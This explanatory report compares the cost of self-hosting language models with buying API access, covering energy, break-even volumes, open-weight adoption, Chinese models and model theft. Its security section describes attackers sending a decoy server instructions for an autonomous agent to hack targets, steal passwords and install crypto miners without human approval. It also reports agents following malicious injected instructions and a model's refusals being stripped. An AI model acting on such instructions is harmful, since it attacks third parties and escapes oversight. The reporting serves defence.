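The best-documented energy figure for a commercial service comes from Google's *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang, Patterson and colleagues, 2025), which found that the median text prompt in the Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours, about what a microwave oven uses in one second. Google's AI chips accounted for 0.14 watt-hours and the processors and memory around them for 0.06. Idle machines kept ready for busy periods added 0.02, as did cooling and other overheads. Counting only the active AI chips in an efficient data centre would have given 0.10 watt-hours, less than half the full figure. The measurement leaves out training, the user's own device and the internet connection. Because it is a median, it is a poor guide to the energy used for long documents, and Google did not publish the number of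 tokens involved.

At $0.15 per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys the electricity for about 28,000 such prompts.

Researchers can measure the energy use of open-weight models directly. *We did the math on AI's energy footprint* (O'Donnell and Crownhart, MIT Technology Review, 2025) uses measurements by the University of Michigan's ML.ENERGY project of the energy GPUs used on a range of text prompts, doubled to allow for cooling and the rest of the server. Llama 3.1 8B used an estimated 114 joules (0.03 watt-hours) per answer, while Llama 3.1 405B, which has about 50 times as many weights, used an estimated 6,706 joules (1.9 watt-hours). The doubling is a rough correction, but it doesn't change the ratio between the two models.

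Long answers also use more energy. *Energy Use of AI Inference* (Oviedo et al., 2025) estimates a median of 0.34 watt-hours per query for models with more than 200 billion weights. With 15 times as many tokens, as a reasoning model might produce, the estimate rises to 4.32 watt-hours. Both figures are calculations for H100 servers, not measurements from a working service.

Batching saves energy as well as money. The table assumes that the two H100s in the running example always draw 3.06 kilowatts and work at their ideal speed.

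| Customers | Energy per million tokens | Electricity cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.9 kWh | $1.33 |
| 8 | 1.2 kWh | $0.18 |
| 64 | 0.22 kWh | $0.03 |
| 137 | 0.15 kWh | $0.02 |

Generating one 120-token summary uses about 1.07 watt-hours on the server with a single customer and 0.03 on the server with 64. The real saving is less than 40-fold, because a GPU draws less power when most of its arithmetic units are waiting for data. Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, measured 46 models on H100s and B200s and found that energy use could vary by a factor of three to five depending on how fully the GPUs were working. It could vary by a factor of 25 depending on the type of task, because some tasks need much longer answers and leave room for fewer requests in a batch.

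The LMSYS test of DeepSeek's model on 96 H100s is a check on the table. The model would use about 0.15 kilowatt-hours per million output tokens, not counting the separate servers for prefill, at the measured speed and assuming that every eight GPUs draw 12.2 kilowatts including cooling.

A hospital with its own two GPUs would use far more energy per letter than the busy shared server, mainly while the GPUs were idle. If the machines averaged a third of their full power over the day, they would use about 24 kilowatt-hours, or 24 watt-hours for each of 1,000 letters. That is roughly 900 times the shared server's figure. The electricity would still cost only $3.70 a day, compared with $132 for renting the GPUs.

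### Limits on the power supply

Electricity can limit the supply of GPUs even though it is a small part of their cost. The world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (April 2026). In November 2026 the International Energy Agency projected that consumption would reach 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the growth (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*). That increase equals a constant draw of about 59 gigawatts. 451 Research, part of S&P Global, estimates that the GPU servers due to ship by the end of 2030 will need more than 60 gigawatts of new data-centre capacity. The two figures are similar in size but measure different things, since data centres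 rarely run at full capacity and many contain no GPUs.

Operators cannot always get that power when they want it. The agency expects delays in grid connections and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging to slow construction. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, developers have planned far more data centres than the grids can now supply, and they will not build all of them. An operator earns nothing from GPUs it has bought but cannot power, so it can afford to pay well above the usual price for power that is available now.

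The hospital's two H100s need about as much power as an electric kettle, which an ordinary server room can supply. A server with eight B300s draws 14 kilowatts, not counting cooling, which is more than many older server rooms can deliver to a single rack. To run Kimi K3 on its own premises, the hospital might first have to install new wiring and cooling. The alternative is to rent space in a data centre, for which it would have to compete with the AI companies.

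## When is self-hosting cheaper than buying access?

Self-hosting costs about the same each month however many tokens an organisation uses, while a hosted provider charges for each token. Self-hosting is therefore cheaper only above a certain volume. That volume depends on the hosted price, the cost of staff and how busy the organisation can keep its hardware. If a host sells the same open-weight model at close to cost, few organisations use enough tokens to save money by self-hosting.

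### The break-even volume

Break-even volume = fixed monthly cost ÷ hosted price per token

The hardware must also be able to produce that many tokens. If it can't, self-hosting costs more than buying access at every volume, because adding machines raises the fixed cost in proportion to the output.

The two H100s in the running example cost about $4,000 to rent for a month of 730 hours. At ideal speed, with 64 requests always in progress, they would produce about 10 billion tokens in that time from the 70-billion-weight model. If a host charged an illustrative $0.60 per million output tokens for the same model, renting the GPUs would break even at 6.7 billion tokens a month. The GPUs would therefore have to average 66% of their ideal output, including nights and weekends.

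Real servers produce fewer tokens than the ideal. If the GPUs reach 75% of their rated bandwidth, they can produce about 7.5 billion tokens a month and must produce 88% of that to break even. With the larger shortfall in Epoch AI's benchmark comparison, they can produce only 2.8 billion, too few to match a price of $0.60. Buying the GPUs and using them for four years lowers the cost to $2.07 per GPU-hour, the earlier estimate for new H100s. The monthly cost then falls to about $3,000 and the break-even volume to 5 billion tokens.

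This example counts only output tokens. Providers also charge for input, at roughly a fifth of the output price according to Patil, and a self-hosted server spends time processing it (prefill). Most of the hospital's traffic is input, since its 1,000 letters a day come to about 24 million input tokens and 3.7 million output tokens a month. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a research firm's profile of the company, a million tokens of input cost $2 with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and $10 with Fable 5.1, while a million tokens of output cost $10 and $50 respectively. The hospital would pay about $85 a month for Sonnet or $426 for Fable. The open-weight model, at $0.60 per million output tokens and a fifth of that for input, would cost about $5.

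All three bills are far below the $4,000 GPU rent. The hospital would have to summarise about 9,400 letters a day for its Fable bill to reach that amount.

### Staff and spare machines

The $4,000 does not include the cost of the engineers who keep the server running. If an engineer costs $15,000 a month, including taxes and benefits, employing one full-time raises the two-GPU server's fixed monthly cost from $4,000 to $19,000. The percentages in the table are shares of the server's ideal output, so the server cannot reach any figure above 100%.

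| Hosted price per million output tokens | Break-even volume, hardware only | Break-even volume with one engineer |
|---|---|---|
| $0.30 | 13.3 billion (132%) | 63 billion (629%) |
| $0.60 | 6.7 billion (66%) | 32 billion (314%) |
| $2 | 2 billion (20%) | 9.5 billion (94%) |
| $10, as for Sonnet 5.5 | 0.4 billion (4%) | 1.9 billion (19%) |

At a hosted price of $0.60, the server saves only about $2,000 a month even when it runs constantly at full capacity, which covers less than one working day a week of the engineer's time.

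A larger installation spreads an engineer's salary over more machines. At 80% of ideal output, each pair of H100s saves about $830 a month, so it takes 18 pairs to pay for one engineer. Together they would produce 145 billion tokens a month, as many as 40,000 hospitals would need if each summarised 1,000 letters a day. An organisation that already runs a GPU cluster for other work is in a better position, since it may need to add only a few machines and a little of its engineers' time.

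Servers also fail. To keep serving everyone when one fails, an organisation with two servers can run each at no more than 50% of capacity, which is below the 66% it needs to break even. With ten servers, it could run each at up to 90%.

### Idle hours

Few organisations can keep a server running at two-thirds of capacity around the clock. An office that works 40 hours a week uses its server at most 24% of the time. It could rent GPUs for working hours only, but in a shortage like that of early 2026, it might find none available in the morning.

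Idle time has a simple effect on the cost of each token:

Actual cost per token = cost per token at full load ÷ utilisation

At 25% utilisation, a token costs four times as much as at full load. In *When “Cheaper” LLM Hosting Gets Expensive*, a post on the website of the American insurer GEICO, company engineer Patil compares self-hosting to renting a car and using a hosted API to calling a ride. Renting is better value for a two-week road trip, while calling a ride is better value for a single errand. Patil advises teams to shortlist steady, heavy workloads for self-hosting and to consider hosted APIs for light or uneven ones. The post's figures come from benchmark tests, so they don't show whether GEICO saved money by self-hosting.

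In those tests, the cost on H100s ranged from $0.21 to $15.25 per million output tokens across models and loads. The highest figure was for Mixtral 8x7B, an old open-weight model, running on two GPUs and receiving one request per second. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then cost slightly less, at $15. At five requests per second, Mixtral's cost fell to $3.16.

Customers may also have to rent more hardware than they need. Microsoft's Azure cloud rented the H100s used in the tests in pairs, but Patil counted the cost of only one GPU for each of the smaller models, assuming someone else was using the other. Without that second user, running Llama 3.1 8B at one request per second would cost $15.20 per million tokens instead of $7.60. Access to Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, cost $12 at the time.

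Most online calculators leave all this out. Patil surveyed more than 15 and found that over 90% take only the model's name and the number of tokens as inputs.

### Why published payback times look short

Studies of purchased hardware usually report a payback time, the number of months before savings on API bills cover the purchase price. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues, 2025) calculates it for nine open-weight models. The paper's introduction gives a payback time of a few months for small models, two years for medium ones and five years for large ones. Its conclusion is more favourable to self-hosting, giving 6 to 24 months for medium models and often more than two years for large ones. The result for each model depends heavily on which commercial model the organisation would otherwise have used.

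| Open-weight model | GPUs | Payback against Claude 4 Opus | Payback against GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | One RTX 5090 gaming card, $2,000 | 0.3 months | 2.5 months |
| Llama 3.3 70B | One A100, $15,000 | 2.3 months | 17.8 months |
| Kimi K2 | Sixteen A100s, $240,000 | 8.7 months | 69.3 months |

For Llama 3.3 70B, Pan and colleagues assume that one A100, an older Nvidia data-centre GPU, produces 190 tokens per second for eight hours each working day, or about 120 million tokens a month. They price a third of these tokens at GPT-5's input rate of $1.25 per million and two thirds at its output rate of $10 per million, so the API bill would be about $853 a month. Electricity for the GPU costs $11 a month, so the organisation saves $842 a month and recovers the $15,000 hardware cost in 17.8 months.

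This leaves out the rest of the server, the space, the repairs and any spare machine. Pan and colleagues list staff among the costs of running a model but leave them out of the formula, and they recommend that later work include staffing and maintenance. The study's mix of input and output tokens also favours self-hosting. The hospital's letters are mostly input, so it would pay an average of $2.39 per million tokens for GPT-5, not the $7.08 implied by the study's mix.

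The biggest problem is that the formula assumes the organisation uses every token its GPUs could produce during working hours. Patil criticises the study for this assumption. The effect is largest for small companies. Pan and colleagues recommend models such as Qwen3-30B to companies that use fewer than 10 million tokens a month, but the payback time of 2.5 months assumes 114 million a month. At 10 million, the same formula gives at least 29 months.

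Some of the study's assumptions make self-hosting look worse than it is. The study assumes a speed of 190 tokens per second, which implies that the A100 handles only about seven requests at a time. An organisation with more demand could batch more requests together and recover its money sooner.

In *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*, Knoop and Holtmann (2026) measured the speed of four open-weight models with 8 to 27 billion weights on Nvidia gaming cards that list for $500 to $2,000. They tested 79 combinations of model, card, precision and workload. Electricity cost $0.001 to $0.04 per million tokens in most of the workloads they highlight. Adding the price of the card, spread over two years of use, brought the total to about $0.02 to $0.09, far below the price of even the cheapest commercial models.

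Those costs assume that the card is busy, and the payback times again depend on volume:

Payback in days = price of the card ÷ (tokens per day × saving per token)

Knoop and Holtmann calculate that a $2,000 RTX 5090 processing 30 million tokens a day pays for itself in 4 days compared with Claude Opus 4.5, 59 days compared with GPT-5 mini and 292 days compared with GPT-5 nano, the cheapest of the three. At 1 million tokens a day, it saves only 23 cents a day compared with GPT-5 nano and takes 8,772 days, or 24 years, to pay for itself. The hospital, with about 920,000 tokens a day, is close to this second case.

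Knoop and Holtmann describe 30 million tokens a day as moderate use by a small team or department. In a department of 50 people, that would be 600,000 tokens per person each day, as much text as several novels. People asking occasional questions don't use that much, though software agents can.

This study also counts only the list price of the card and leaves out the rest of the computer, a spare and labour. The energy measurements cover the GPU alone, and the authors estimate that the rest of the system would add 20% to 40%. They treat the cheap commercial models as comparable to the open-weight ones, but their quality tests measured only how much accuracy each open-weight model lost through quantisation. Gemma 3 12B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 62% to 58% when they stored the model in Nvidia's four-bit format.

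One example in the paper assumes more output than the hardware can produce. It estimates that processing 10 million document queries a month on a single RTX 5090 would use $290 of electricity, which is enough to run about nine such cards day and night for the month. At the speed Knoop and Holtmann measured for 8,000-token prompts, one card would take about nine months to generate the tokens for one month's queries.

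Their tests do show how an organisation can pool its own demand. They loaded three sets of small weight adjustments, called LoRA adapters, on top of one copy of Qwen3-8B, so that customer support, technical writing and another task could each have a specialised model. An RTX 5090 handled 64 requests at a time across the three adapters and produced 1,683 tokens per second, with a typical wait of 0.4 seconds for the first token. A company whose departments share a server this way will leave its hardware idle for fewer hours than one that buys a card for each department.

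### How hosted prices relate to cost

If one host of an open-weight model charges far more than the model costs to run, another can offer the same model for less. This competition keeps profit margins low, so an organisation saves little by hosting the model itself to avoid paying them. Commercial hosts also have the advantage of full-time engineers and enough traffic to process requests in larger batches.

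Prices don't fall to cost immediately. In March 2025 DeepSeek published a calculation of what it could earn from its own open-weight models. Over 24 hours, its service used an average of about 1,814 GPUs, which would have cost $87,072 at $2 per GPU-hour. It processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens. Charging the full price of its R1 model for all these tokens would have brought in $562,027. DeepSeek called this a 545% margin, dividing profit by cost. Profit as a share of revenue, the more usual measure, would have been 85%.

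DeepSeek called the margin theoretical because its real revenue was much lower. It charged less for V3 than for R1, offered its website and app for free, and discounted its prices at night. The cost figure covers only GPU rent, not staff or research. But it gives a rough estimate of a large provider's serving cost, about $0.52 per million output tokens, including processing the prompts. R1's output price was $2.19 per million tokens, so another efficient host had room to charge less.

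The developer of a closed model decides who may sell it, so it can charge well above the cost of serving the model, limited mainly by the price of rival models. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic expects a second adjusted profit as its IPO nears*, put Anthropic's margin at 80%, excluding training costs. Palazzolo, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, put it at 85% in October, after the company published the prospectus for its stock-market listing.

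Much less is left after paying for all of the company's computing. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports revenue of $11.6 billion and computing costs of $5.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026. For the third quarter, Sacra gives revenue of $16.96 billion and computing costs of $9.86 billion, which leaves 42% of revenue. Sacra warns that this isn't a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers), because the computing costs include other work. If serving customers took 15% to 20% of revenue, it would have cost $2.5 billion to $3.4 billion, at most about a third of the computing costs. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had returned to an operating loss.

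OpenAI's 2025 accounts, which a journalist made public, show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. These totals don't give a gross margin. A company can earn a good profit on each token and still lose money overall because it spends more on training the next model.

A hosted price also pays for the provider's risk of idle hardware. Tully reports that Anthropic can't cancel 70% of its computing contracts by value, but its customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Sacra's figures put payments due in the year from October 2026 at $69.8 billion, about four times third-quarter revenue. A customer who self-hosts takes on the same kind of risk on a smaller scale, without other customers to use the hardware when it would otherwise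 be idle.

### Low prices, falling prices and discounts

Some hosted prices may be below cost. PitchBook's *Anthropic is winning on value not price* (2026) argues that a price cut comes out of the provider's gross margin unless better hardware or higher utilisation offsets it, so a low price can reflect either an efficient service or a subsidy. Customers can't easily tell which. A provider also has a reason to sell cheaply when GPUs it has already paid for would otherwise sit idle, since almost any price above the cost of electricity earns more than leaving them unused.

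A customer benefits from a subsidised price while it lasts. If one host of an open-weight model raises its price, the customer can move to another, so a price rise is a greater danger with a closed model. Buying hardware to protect against a price rise is also risky, because prices have mostly fallen. Pan and colleagues used a price of $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens for Claude 4 Opus. Opus 5.5 costs $4 and $20. At those prices, their formula gives a payback time of 33 months for the sixteen A100s running Kimi K2, up from 8.7. An organisation that bought the GPUs in 2025 because of the original figure would not yet have recovered its money.

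Discounts raise the break-even volume further. According to Patil, providers typically take about 50% off for batch jobs, which they can run whenever they have spare capacity. If the hospital could wait until the next morning for its summaries, its Fable bill would fall from $426 to about $213 a month.

Providers also charge less for a prompt that begins with the same text as an earlier one. The server keeps the key-value cache for the shared text and skips that part of prefill. Patil puts the saving at roughly 90% of the price of the repeated input. Suppose the hospital sent 3,000 tokens of instructions and sample summaries with every letter. At Fable's full input price, this would add about $912 a month. With caching, it would add about $91, plus any storage fee. A self-hosted server can reuse its cache in the same way, which saves computing time but doesn't reduce the rent.

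### The same model or a different one

Many claims that self-hosting saves money compare a small open-weight model on the organisation's own hardware with a leading closed model bought through an API. Most of the saving in such a comparison comes from changing the model. Suppose an organisation uses 1 billion output tokens a month, ignoring input:

| Arrangement | Monthly cost |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 through an API | $10,000 |
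| 70-billion-weight model on two rented H100s, no staff cost | $4,000 |
| The same model and GPUs, with one engineer | $19,000 |
| The same model from a host at $0.60 per million | $600 |

Moving from Sonnet to the GPUs appears to save $6,000 a month. Paying a host to run the same open-weight model would save $9,400 and require no hardware. The relevant comparison is therefore between the host's $600 and the $4,000 or $19,000 for self-hosting.

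The payback studies would have reached very different results with this comparison. If Pan and colleagues had compared running Llama 3.3 70B on their A100 with buying the same model from a host at $0.60 per million tokens, they would have found that the organisation saved about $62 a month and needed 20 years to recover the $15,000.

Comparing different models is reasonable if both do the job well enough, but the payback times don't include any cost for worse answers. On the benchmarks Pan and colleagues used, Llama 3.3 70B scored about 28 percentage points below GPT-5 on average, while Qwen3-235B roughly matched it.

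Small differences in quality can cost more than the tokens. If a cheaper model made one extra mistake in every hundred letters, and a doctor took five minutes to correct each one, the corrections would take about 25 hours a month. Even at $50 an hour, that would cost roughly $1,270, three times the hospital's bill for Fable 5.1.

An organisation that wants to replace a leading closed model with one nearly as capable needs a much larger server. Renting eight B300s to run Kimi K3 costs about $54,000 a month at the on-demand rate. Opus 5.5 costs $20 per million output tokens, so renting the server breaks even at 2.7 billion output tokens a month before staff costs, or about 1,000 tokens per second day and night. A large software company whose coding agents run continuously might use that many, but it would still have to check whether an independent host could sell it access to Kimi K3 for less.

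## What besides cost decides whether an organisation hosts its own model?

Buying access is cheaper for most organisations, so those that self-host usually have other reasons, above all keeping confidential text on machines they control. Several other advantages claimed for self-hosting come from the open-weight model itself, so an organisation can also get them by paying another company to host the model.

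### Reasons to buy access

The best models are usually closed, though the gap is small and has sometimes disappeared. Within a day of its release in July 2026, the open-weight Kimi K3 overtook Claude Fable 5 on a popular leaderboard for coding web interfaces (The Wire China, 2026). The head of the software company DevRev said that open-weight models were almost as accurate as the leading closed ones on enterprise tasks (Gillin, 2026). He was relying on DevRev's own benchmark, and the result may not hold for harder work. Companies still spend far more on closed models.

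Buying access also lets an organisation use more capacity on busy days without paying for it on quiet ones. VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) surveyed people at organisations with at least 100 employees, and consultants who serve them. Of the organisations running AI in production, 81% estimated that the GPUs they use sit idle at least half the time. Demand can also outgrow a server. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) shows that weekly traffic through the company's gateway rose from 5.4 trillion to 250 trillion tokens in a year, largely because of software agents, which call a model many times to finish one task. Some of that growth came from new customers, but an organisation that starts using agents could still need much more hardware within months.

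New models can require new hardware. The sixteen A100s that Pan and colleagues priced for Kimi K2 in 2025 have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, too little for the weights of its successor, Kimi K3, even at four bits each. A customer of a hosted service would only have to change the model's name in its requests, test the new model and pay the new price.

Heavy users also want many models at once. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) gives figures from Vercel, a software company that runs a gateway to many models. Teams that sent 100 to 1,000 requests a month regularly used one model on average, while those that sent more than 10 million used 35. Few organisations could keep 35 models loaded on their own GPUs without leaving most of those GPUs idle.

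Many organisations also lack the staff to host a model. The investment firm a16z surveyed chief information officers at 100 of the world's 2,000 largest public companies for *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026). According to The Decoder, more than a third preferred closed models because the models improved faster, their own companies had few AI specialists, and they worried about data security. Security is also a common argument for self-hosting, but some companies may trust a large provider's security team more than their own. The survey appeared in January 2026, before open-weight use rose sharply, so opinions may have changed.

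### Reasons to self-host

Confidentiality is the best reason to self-host. If the hospital runs a model on its own machines, it doesn't have to rely on anyone else's retention policy. Some organisations pay for this control. According to Sacra's *Enterprise LLMs Chosen by Infrastructure Fit*, Cohere, a model developer whose customers include the Canadian bank RBC, gets about 85% of its revenue from private deployments. That figure includes deployments in private cloud accounts as well as in customers' own buildings, and Cohere specialises in such work.

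Self-hosting also makes it easier to follow residency rules, which require data to stay in a particular country. The organisation knows where its machine is, while a gateway customer has to check every company that might handle a request. But a hosted service that guarantees a region may also satisfy these rules.

A self-hosted model stays the same until its owner changes it. If the hospital tested a model on 500 letters, it could rely on the results for as long as it kept the same weights and settings. The developer of a closed model can retire it, and a provider can alter a model without announcing the change. A company can keep using a downloaded model even if the developer changes the terms for newer versions (IANS, *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI*, 2026), but it can't be sure of getting those versions. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and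 Wang, 2026) describes an emerging Chinese policy that would restrict the most sensitive models to domestic use.

Providers can also cut customers off. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that in October 2026 Anthropic said it had banned tens of thousands of accounts it linked to distillation and reduced the quotas of suspected accounts. Anthropic said its detection system had a false-positive rate below 0.1%, but acknowledged that its measures could disrupt legitimate users. If that rate applies to accounts, up to one legitimate customer in a thousand could lose access by mistake.

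Depending on a few providers makes this risk worse. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) says three providers handle about 88% of US enterprises' production API use. Its author works for Reflection, which develops open-weight models and so benefits from this argument. A customer that pays a host to run an open-weight model has some protection without owning GPUs, because it can move to another host.

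An organisation can also adapt an open-weight model by training it further on its own data. Developers have published more than 151,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family, according to Constellation Research. Adapting a model doesn't require self-hosting either. Fireworks, a commercial host, told customers that more than 95% of its traffic goes to models specialised on customers' own data.

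### How much business use goes to open-weight models?

Published figures range from about a fifth of use to more than three quarters, depending on whose use they measure. The lowest is from *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, which covers enterprises in general and was published by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. Keenable's compilation of surveys, *There is no single open-vs-proprietary share*, reports that Menlo's figure for late 2025 came from about 500 US enterprise decision-makers.

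The data company Databricks measures traffic through its own gateway, which more than 10,000 organisations use, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026). The shares in the table come from Blake's *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (2026).

| Source | Whose use | Date (2026) | Open-weight share of use | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures | Enterprises | September–November | 19%, up from 11% a year earlier | 4% |
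| Blake | Databricks customers | November | 30.9% of tokens, up from 7.3% in July | – |
| Constellation Research | Vercel gateway customers | June | 29% of tokens | Under 4% |
| Constellation Research | Vercel gateway customers | 22 August | 62% of tokens | – |
| OpenRouter | Its own customers | Late November | 78% of tokens, up from 31% a year earlier | Just over a quarter |

The gateways' figures probably overstate the share across all businesses. Developers often use a gateway to compare prices, while a company that buys only Claude can go straight to Anthropic. Databricks counts only the models it hosts in this comparison, which leaves out requests that its gateway forwards to outside providers. Shares of tokens also give agents a lot of weight, since in November agents sent 79% of OpenRouter's tokens but only 21% of its requests.

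The sources agree that open-weight use is growing and that open-weight models have a much smaller share of spending than of use. On both gateways, the average open-weight token cost roughly a tenth as much as the average closed one. In August, Anthropic's models accounted for about 12% of the tokens on OpenRouter but half of customer spending there, according to Fortune (2026). Companies seem willing to pay for the strongest models when the task justifies it.

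None of these figures measures how many organisations self-host. A gateway doesn't record requests that a company sends to its own server. Most of the open-weight traffic it does record goes to commercial hosts, which is why Constellation Research expects companies to adopt open-weight models faster than they adopt self-hosting. Many companies could not give a reliable answer if asked, since 27% of respondents in the VentureBeat survey did not know, or could not say with confidence, which of their models were open-weight.

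### Chinese models in American companies

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The committees' Republican chairmen concluded that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and competitive with leading American systems. They also found that no American open-weight model matched their combination of price and performance. The best American one came tenth in the latest independent ranking they reviewed, behind six Chinese models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

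The committees examined three companies. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on a US service provider's machines. One model handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a model from Moonshot AI. This became public only when an independent developer identified the Moonshot model.

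Some of the chairmen's security objections apply wherever a company runs the model. Bot Mutiny reports that the chairmen cited research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive topics. The think tank CNAS (2026) reported that agents based on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. An agent can encounter such instructions in an email or on a web page, and running it on the company's own server doesn't help it resist them.

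Other objections give companies weaker reasons to avoid these models. The committees accept that running a model in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending data to China. They also warn that someone spent an estimated $4,400 to cut the refusal rate of a model by the Chinese company Zhipu from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. A lower refusal rate helps attackers, but they can download the weights whether or not Airbnb uses Qwen.

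The chairmen compare the trend to the spread of Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment. DoorDash's evidence suggests that models are easier to replace. The company estimated that replacing one model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch models almost immediately for most other uses. The chairmen respond that a model is harder to trace than equipment because companies can rename it and build it into other products, a point that Composer 2 supports.

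The chairmen recommend banning Chinese models from federal contract work and high-risk parts of critical infrastructure. They also recommend an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product. In October Zhou found no general ban on commercial use of Chinese models, but Congress was considering restrictions on government purchases that would also cover software built on them. A company that sells to the government could therefore have to stop using a model even though it has its own copy of the weights.

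### Self-hosting moves the security burden

An organisation that self-hosts has to do the security work that a provider would otherwise do, and attackers look for organisations that don't do it. LLMjacking is the use of someone else's model without permission and at the owner's expense.

*Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes a decoy that the security company Symantec set up in summer 2026 to look like an unprotected AI service. Attackers sent it the complete instructions for an AI agent, expecting a real model to carry them out. The agent was to scan the internet for targets, break into common web software, steal databases and passwords, and install programs that mine cryptocurrency. It could take up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The next day the decoy received another request, to decode a hidden script that would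 have installed mining software.

The decoy recorded these requests but did not run them. It received more than 127,000 requests in all, mostly from people or programs searching for model servers, trying stolen API keys or looking for exposed configuration files. In an earlier test, the security company GreyNoise recorded more than 91,000 attack sessions on its decoy between October 2025 and January 2026, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are going after top LLM services by cracking misconfigured proxies*. Attackers are clearly searching widely, but these counts don't measure how many real servers they have taken over.

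The targets included test systems that staff had set up in a hurry and self-hosted servers that accept requests from anyone by default. The hospital could avoid the simplest attacks by keeping its model server off the public internet, requiring a login and checking the logs for unfamiliar users.

Customers who buy access face a similar attack, because a thief can use a stolen API key to send requests at their expense, and the bill can grow faster. Someone who hijacked the hospital's two GPUs would slow down its summaries and use more electricity, but the rent would stay at about $4,000 a month. Someone who used a stolen key to generate 1,000 tokens per second with Claude Fable 5.1 would cost the hospital $4,320 a day at the list price. A spending limit would cap the loss. The provider might also notice the unusual traffic and block the key, whereas the hospital would have to detect misuse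 of its own server itself.

### Arrangements in between

In a private cloud deployment, the model runs on rented machines in an account the customer controls. The customer can run an open-weight model there, and some developers of closed models, such as Cohere, will install theirs. This keeps the customer's text away from other companies' model services and avoids buying hardware. The customer still has to trust the cloud company, but confidential computing can reduce the trust required by using hardware to shield data from the machine's operator.

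Under a zero-retention contract, the provider promises not to store prompts or answers after it has replied. This helps if the hospital worries about the provider's staff reading old letters or about stored data being stolen later. It doesn't help if a rule forbids sending the letters at all, because the provider's server still has to process the text. Zero retention may also be unavailable for the newest models, as the terms for Fable 5.2 on Bedrock show.

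An organisation can also host a model for some requests and buy access for others. Dataconomy (2025) reported that the consulting firm McKinsey recommended that companies with varied work use a hosted API for public-facing services and self-hosted open-weight models for sensitive or high-volume tasks. The hospital could summarise patients' letters on its own server and send questions about published treatment guidelines to a leading closed model.

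The safest way to divide requests is by the program that sends them. If the letter-summarising software can reach only the local server, it cannot send a patient's letter outside. A program that reads each request and classifies it as confidential or not is more flexible, but one mistake would send a patient's details outside. Dividing requests also affects cost, because each request sent to an outside provider leaves the hospital's own GPUs less used.

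## What would someone gain by stealing a model?

Stealing a closed model's weights saves the thief the cost of developing the model, but not the cost of running it. Running it often costs a thief more than buying access would, because the thief has too few requests to use a server's full capacity. Most organisations would therefore lose money by using stolen weights, even if nobody caught them. The exceptions are mainly thieves who can't buy access, who already own plenty of hardware, or who want to do things with the weights that no provider allows.

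### What a leading model costs to develop

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, cost about $490 million to train. It reached the same figure using either the rental price of the GPUs or their purchase price plus electricity. A chart in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, based on Epoch AI's data up to July 2026, shows the most expensive training run costing about ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023.

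These figures cover only the final training run, the one that produces the released model. Before that run, a developer tests ideas at smaller scales, generates artificial training data and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared spending on final runs with spending on this other work at OpenAI and at two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu).

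| Developer | Period | All research computing | Final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | About $5 billion | About $480 million (10%) |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | About $27 million (12%) |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | About $32 million (23%) |

The totals for the Chinese companies come from their stock-market documents. The cost of the final runs is less certain, because Denain and Wu had to make assumptions about GPU prices and how efficiently each company used its GPUs.

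A low figure for a final training run can be misleading. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on the final run of its V3 model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, points out that this figure excludes earlier research and experiments, and that analysts put DeepSeek's hardware spending at well over $500 million.

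Staff are the other large expense. In a 2024 study of models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, Epoch AI found that staff made up 29% to 49% of development costs.

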